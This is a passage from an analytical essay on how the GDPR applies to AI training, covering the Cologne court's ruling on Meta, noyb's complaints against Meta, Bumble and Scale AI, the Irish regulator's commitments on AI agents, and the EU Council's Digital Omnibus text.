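This is the weakest part of the judgment. The brother can search for his own name and ask a search engine to remove a link, but he cannot look through Meta's training data, and the court said that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. If Article 9 makes large-scale training impossible, that is a good reason for legislators to change it, but it does not justify a court reading an extra condition into it. The Cologne judges were not certain either, and said that a full trial might have to refer the point to the Court of Justice. According to Loschelder (2025), the ruling is final but settles only the urgent application.

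Consent would not fully solve the problem of other people's data. The woman could agree to the use of her own information but not her brother's. If Meta had to get opt-in consent, as Schrems wants, it would use far fewer such photos, but it would still need a legal basis for using what they reveal about other people.

The court also rejected an argument under the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. It considered that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set was not "combining" them, because Meta did not link one person's data across the two services.

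### Objecting after the training

People have the right to object "at any time". noyb and the Norwegian Consumer Council accused Meta of putting a deadline on this right, because only people who objected before 27 May could keep their posts out of the first round of training. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that a later objection works for future training but cannot remove the influence of posts that Meta has already used.

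Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave such data out of later training rounds, and the judges expected the information to fade. Leaving it out later does not change the current model. noyb also points out that anyone can download Meta's Llama models, so Meta can hardly recall or update the copies.

Someone who opted in and later withdrew their consent could not remove their posts from a finished model either, but they would have made a choice before the training began. With an opt-out, people who miss the message don't get to choose before training, so the irreversibility of training is one of Schrems's better arguments for consent.

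### The threatened lawsuit

noyb's cease-and-desist letter relied on the EU's collective redress directive, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. They can seek an injunction to stop an unlawful practice, or redress, such as compensation for the people affected. noyb has this status in Austria and Ireland. It says it can bring such cases in various countries, so it would not have to wait for the DPC. It also says that a successful injunction would force Meta to delete any unlawfully trained model, and to delete the whole model if European data was mixed in with the rest.

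In May 2025 noyb estimated possible damages of €200 billion, based on €500 for each of about 400 million European users. In August it used 274 million users in the EU instead, which gives €137 billion. Both estimates assume, unrealistically, that every user claims and that a court awards each of them the full €500. The GDPR provides compensation for damage, so users would have to show more than a breach. The directive also requires people who live outside the country where the court sits to opt in to a compensation claim, and most probably wouldn't.

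noyb has not sued Meta over AI training. It must publish a list of its collective actions, and on 12 November 2026, eighteen months after the letter, noyb still described the injunction as "Planned", with no court and no filing date. The only action it listed as filed was against the credit agency CRIF in Vienna. The Cologne ruling would not bind an Austrian or Irish court, but Meta could cite it, and the delay has already cost noyb its chance to stop the first round of training.

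### Bumble's "Okay" button

noyb's complaint against Bumble concerns a much smaller use of data. In December 2023 the company added "AI Icebreakers" to Bumble for Friends, a section of its dating app for finding friends. The feature drafts an opening message suited to the other person's profile, and to do so it sends profile data to OpenAI. Members saw a banner announcing that AI would help them start chatting, with a button marked "Okay". If they closed it without clicking, it returned each time they opened the app, according to noyb's *Bumble's AI icebreakers are mainly breaking EU law* (2025).

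A person who clicks "Okay" might well think they have given consent. But consent must be free, and a banner that keeps coming back until people accept it hardly leaves them free to refuse. Bumble did not claim to have consent. After the complainant had asked several times for access to her data, the company told her that it relied on legitimate interest. noyb therefore accuses Bumble both of having no valid legal basis and of using a banner that misled people about which basis it relied on.

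A company relying on legitimate interest has to notify users, and Bumble could argue that its banner was only a notice. But the banner kept returning until users clicked "Okay", which isn't necessary for a notice, and noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld said the banner created "a false sense of control".

Bumble would also find it harder than Meta to pass the necessity test. Meta argued that it needed posts from a great many people to train a model. An icebreaker needs only the profiles of the two people about to talk, and Bumble could limit the feature to pairs who have both agreed to it. One person's consent would not be enough, because the message draws on the other person's profile.

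Bumble also faces a problem with sensitive data, because the complainant's profile included her sexual orientation, which noyb says Bumble could use only with explicit consent. In Cologne, it helped Meta that its users had published their posts to everyone. A profile meant for other members of a dating app is less clearly public, and Bumble would be sending a particular person's details to OpenAI to write about that person. Even the Cologne court's lenient reading of Article 9 would therefore do little to help Bumble.

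noyb announced the complaint on 26 June 2025, having filed it with Austria's DSB. It asked the authority to stop the unlawful use of data, require a proper legal basis and consider a fine. No decision is publicly known.

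## Data protection law as a check on AI firms, and the Digital Omnibus

In the cases against OpenAI, Meta and Bumble, Schrems relies on the existing GDPR and has not asked for a special law on AI. He argues that companies must comply with the GDPR even when they adopt a new technology. noyb's argument against OpenAI, that technology must follow the law and not the reverse, also applies to Meta. On this view, a company that can't tell sensitive posts from harmless ones, or remove a post from a finished model, should not train on the posts.

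The GDPR applies to most large AI developers because they train on text about real people, and it lets regulators stop a use of data or order the data deleted. But it protects people only against misuse of their data. noyb blurs the difference between data misuse and other AI risks in *AI* (2026), where it complains that governments want to loosen the rules even though the heads of AI companies warn of enormous risks from their own products. Those warnings are mostly about what powerful systems might do, and stricter consent rules for Facebook posts would do little to reduce that danger.

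Schrems thinks the rules are good enough and that the problem is weak enforcement. Companies have little reason to obey if cases rarely end in a fine. He also argues that looser rules would mostly help the large American companies that already hold Europeans' data.

### Few sanctions, some changed products

The law professor Théodore Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, largely agrees with Schrems about sanctions. Days before the Rome court annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. The Luxembourg court largely upheld the findings of violations but ruled that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Authorities have published plenty of guidance on training language models, and Christakis sees a widening gap between that guidance and formal enforcement.

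But regulators have made companies change their products even without lasting fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. Italy still bans the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Christakis credits the DPC with Meta's 2024 pause, and writes that Meta resumed training under conditions that "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

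That is generous, because Meta's new safeguards were real improvements but it still trained on adults' public posts without asking for consent. Christakis himself distinguishes between talks that improve a particular practice and formal decisions that set out the rules for the whole market. noyb needs formal decisions, because a concession that a regulator negotiates with one company gives the next complainant no precedent.

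The DPC defends its approach in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a September review of its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss a product with the DPC before they start using people's data, so that the regulator can influence the design. The DPC calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and keeps it separate from formal inquiries. This kind of AI work grew significantly, partly because of generative AI. Early intervention suits AI training because a ruling five years later can hardly remove anyone's posts from a model. But the process depends on companies' cooperation, and the people whose data is at stake have no part in it.

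On 4 December 2026 the DPC announced that several global technology companies had committed not to train AI on private communications. This may be the regulator's most important result so far. The companies had planned to train on messages obtained through AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and may need access to the user's email or chats. Someone who connects an agent to their inbox also exposes everyone who has written to them. In the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the regulator called training on private communications "not compliant with the GDPR". Several of the companies also promised not to train on special category data.

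This supports Schrems's claim that existing law binds AI, because the DPC didn't need an AI-specific rule to object. It is also awkward for noyb, which has accused the DPC of inaction. But the DPC did not name the companies or issue a formal decision, so outsiders can't easily check whether the companies keep their commitments. The DPC also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, whereas Schrems wants companies to ask first.

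### What the Commission proposed

The EU may change the GDPR before the courts have settled how it applies to AI. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is one law that amends many others. The package contained two proposals (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). One postponed parts of the EU's AI Act and became law in July 2026. The other, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

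The Digital Omnibus's new Article 88c would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The Commission attached safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. It also proposed an exception to the ban on using special category data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says this would cover sensitive data "you never wanted but cannot fully avoid" when training AI.

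The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital *pseudonymises* patient records by replacing names with numbers, then gives the records to a software company but keeps the list that links numbers to names. Under the proposal, the records would remain personal data for the hospital, but not for the company if it could not reasonably identify the patients. The GDPR would then not apply to the company's use of them. The EU Court of Justice had ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, and the Commission's wording was supposed to codify this.

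Another change would let companies refuse or charge for access requests they consider abusive. The change is not specific to AI, but Schrems's dispute with OpenAI began with an access request, so a wider power to refuse them could stop similar cases early.

The Commission said the package was needed to restore Europe's competitiveness and estimated that it would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Companies' lawyers welcomed the AI clauses. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* argues that the clauses would add legal certainty where the current rules are hard to apply, and that they are not a "fundamental policy reversal".

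The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, were less convinced in their joint opinion of 10 February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they opposed the new definition and saw no need for a clause on AI and legitimate interest. If legislators kept the clause, the authorities wanted it to clarify how companies must assess their interest, spell out the right to object and require more transparency. They also wanted clearer limits on the exception for sensitive data. They did not oppose simplification in general and supported, for instance, the proposals on reporting data breaches.

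White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The new definition was probably the most far-reaching of the AI-related changes because it would take some data outside the GDPR altogether for the company holding it, whereas Article 88c concerns one legal basis within the GDPR.

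### What the Council agreed

The Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments, initially rejected the AI clause, Article 88c. In April 2026 Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Denmark complained in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI without the clause. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

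Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and in September a leaked Irish draft brought the clause back as Article 88bis. ETUCE, a European federation of teachers' unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had lost the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. After lobbying by some governments, the presidency then added a reference to the right to object, as Ströbele Romero reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). On 7 October national ambassadors failed to agree, but on 21 October they approved a revised text (ST-14756-2026).

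*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the main provisions of the Digital Omnibus. Article 88bis allows companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) GDPR. They do not need consent, but Article 6(1)(f) still requires them to weigh their interest against people's rights. The Council also specified that safeguards and the right to object apply to all use of personal data for AI, whatever its legal basis.

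The exception for special category data covers only data that ends up in a training set incidentally. A company may not collect such data on purpose and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the AI's output and away from third parties.

The Council dropped the Commission's new definition of personal data but kept part of the idea in a new Article 25a. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party who cannot identify the people behind it. In the hospital example, the software company could still benefit from this rule, unless it was only processing the records on the hospital's behalf. If it passed the records to someone who could identify the patients, the GDPR would apply again. The EDPB would have to explain what counts as adequate pseudonymisation.

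The Council also removed a proposal to make websites respect privacy choices that people set once in their browser. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, notes that the proposal was the only part of the package civil-society groups had welcomed.

### A post from 2016

Suppose a man wrote publicly on Facebook in 2016 that he had lost his job, and Meta wants to train a new model on the post. Under current law, Meta must pass the three-step test for legitimate interest. The man could argue that nobody in 2016 expected this use. A court in Cologne declined to stop Meta's training despite that argument, but a judge in Vienna could decide differently. The man can also object to the use of his post, ideally before the training starts.

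Under the Council's text, he could no longer argue that training AI always requires consent. Meta would still have to show necessity and win the balancing test, and he could still object. He could also still argue about what he could expect in 2016, but that argument might count for less. The Cologne court already gave Meta's interest extra weight because of the AI Act, and a GDPR article specifically on AI would give judges a stronger reason to do so.

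The outcome changes more clearly if the man also mentioned his sister's depression. Her health is special category data, and she did not publish it. Under present law, Meta has to rely on the Cologne court's doubtful view that the ban on processing such data applies only once she asks for removal. The Council's exception would give Meta a proper legal basis if the remark was in the training data incidentally, but Meta would have to delete the remark on finding it. This duty would protect her better than the Cologne ruling in one respect, because it would not depend on her knowing that the post exists. However, it would apply only if Meta found the remark among billions of others.

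If he had told a friend about his job in a private message, Article 88bis would not obviously exclude that message, because the clause is not limited to public posts. The DPC says that training on private messages currently breaches the GDPR. It could still say so under the new text, but companies would have a new argument against that position.

### Is it "digital expropriation"?

noyb called the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, using personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, and companies' interests would generally override people's rights. Schrems said that Google, Meta and Microsoft could use everything they had collected "with almost no limits".

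The provisions Cornelißen describes do not go that far. A company with a legitimate interest can still fail the legal test if it did not need the data or if the intrusion was too serious. Rudl likewise reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis, with a right to object, though he calls that basis shaky. The provisions also would not take away any right to consent that courts have clearly recognised.

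The teachers' unions make noyb's argument more carefully. They accept that the balancing test would formally remain, but fear that the new article would create a presumption that AI development is valuable to society, which would favour companies when the test is applied. This worry is realistic, since it is hard to see why governments would fight for a year over a clause that merely confirms existing law. The clause's supporters would answer that companies want certainty, but companies can only get more certainty if regulators and courts become less likely to rule against them.

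noyb also says the Council's safeguards are empty, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures already apply to any use of data. That is mostly right. The right to object currently covers uses based on legitimate interest or a public task, so extending it to every legal basis would add something, but few companies train AI on any other basis. The Commission's unconditional right to object would have been worth more. Under Article 21, people must give reasons relating to their own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

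noyb is on firmer ground when it criticises the clause's breadth. Article 88bis covers operating AI as well as training it, so Bumble could cite it for its chat suggestions. The GDPR has so far applied the same rules to every technology. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to the clause for departing from this principle, according to Ströbele Romero, and Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data. With a special rule for AI, companies have a reason to describe ordinary data processing as AI.

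The accuracy principle would not change. A company with a valid legal basis must still correct false statements about people, so Article 88bis would not defeat noyb's complaints against OpenAI.

### Germany's vote

noyb says that the Council approved the clause with the support of Germany. Yet Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because the ambassadors voted on the whole package. Germany had pressed for looser rules throughout the negotiations and even proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR. Its reported objections to the final text concerned trade secrets, the lack of an impact assessment and cookie banners. noyb is therefore probably right that Germany supported the AI clause, but it should have told its readers that Germany voted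 no. Estonia's vote is easier to read as opposition to the clause, since it had argued against it.

### Who would benefit?

Schrems called the clause the "biggest gift" that member states had ever made to US Big Tech. noyb argues that most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with American ones, so permission to use data benefits companies such as Google and Meta most. It adds that data European companies collect could flow to American or Chinese providers whose services they use.

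In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Robin Berjon similarly argues that the AI clauses in the Commission's version would create new legal uncertainty, which large companies can pay lawyers to manage and small ones can't. He also finds the promised savings too small to justify changing a fundamental-rights law. By his reading of the Commission's figures, all of its simplification packages together, not just the digital one, would save less than €12 billion a year, or about 0.07% of the EU's GDP.

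Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative and one of the two MEPs leading the European Parliament's work on the file, takes the opposite view, that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. But she shares some of Schrems's concern about who profits. She would prefer that European companies used European data, and wants to bring it into trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least have to pay for it.

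A European start-up with no users could rely on Article 88bis to train on text from the web, and it needs legal certainty more than Google does. If rivals built better models without social media data, as noyb argued against Meta, a vast archive of posts is probably less of an advantage than Schrems now implies. But Salla has to explain how a rule that applies equally to American companies would help Europeans catch up with them. The largest platforms hold private messages, photos and search histories that no start-up can collect from the web, and they would benefit most from the clause if regulators allowed its use for such data.

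### Parliament's turn

The Council's text is only a negotiating position. Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a final law. By then Ireland's six-month presidency will have ended, so another government will negotiate for the Council.

Parliament is divided. Salla shares responsibility for the file with Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat who says she will not compromise on data protection. Kaljurand said there were more than 1,500 amendments. noyb has rated over 1,000 of them, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts 248 from Salla's centre-right group, the European People's Party, that would weaken privacy and 24 that would strengthen it. For the social democrats, it counts 25 that would weaken privacy and 37 that would strengthen it. These are a campaigner's ratings, and one important amendment can matter more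 than fifty minor ones, but the gap between the groups is too wide for the method alone to explain.

noyb is meanwhile bringing new cases under the present law. On 27 October 2026, less than a week after the Council vote, it announced five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against the American company Scale AI. Scale AI runs Outlier, a platform on which more than 900,000 freelancers write prompts and rank chatbots' answers to train AI for customers such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) accuses the company of invasive tracking and of making workers pass a biometric check before they can earn money.

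These complaints extend noyb's AI work to the people who help build models, beyond those whose data is used in models or whose names appear in their output. The Omnibus could also affect this case, because the Council's text includes an exception for biometric identity checks, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Scale AI may try to rely on the exception if it becomes law before the authorities decide, though workers who must pass the check to get paid have little freedom to refuse.
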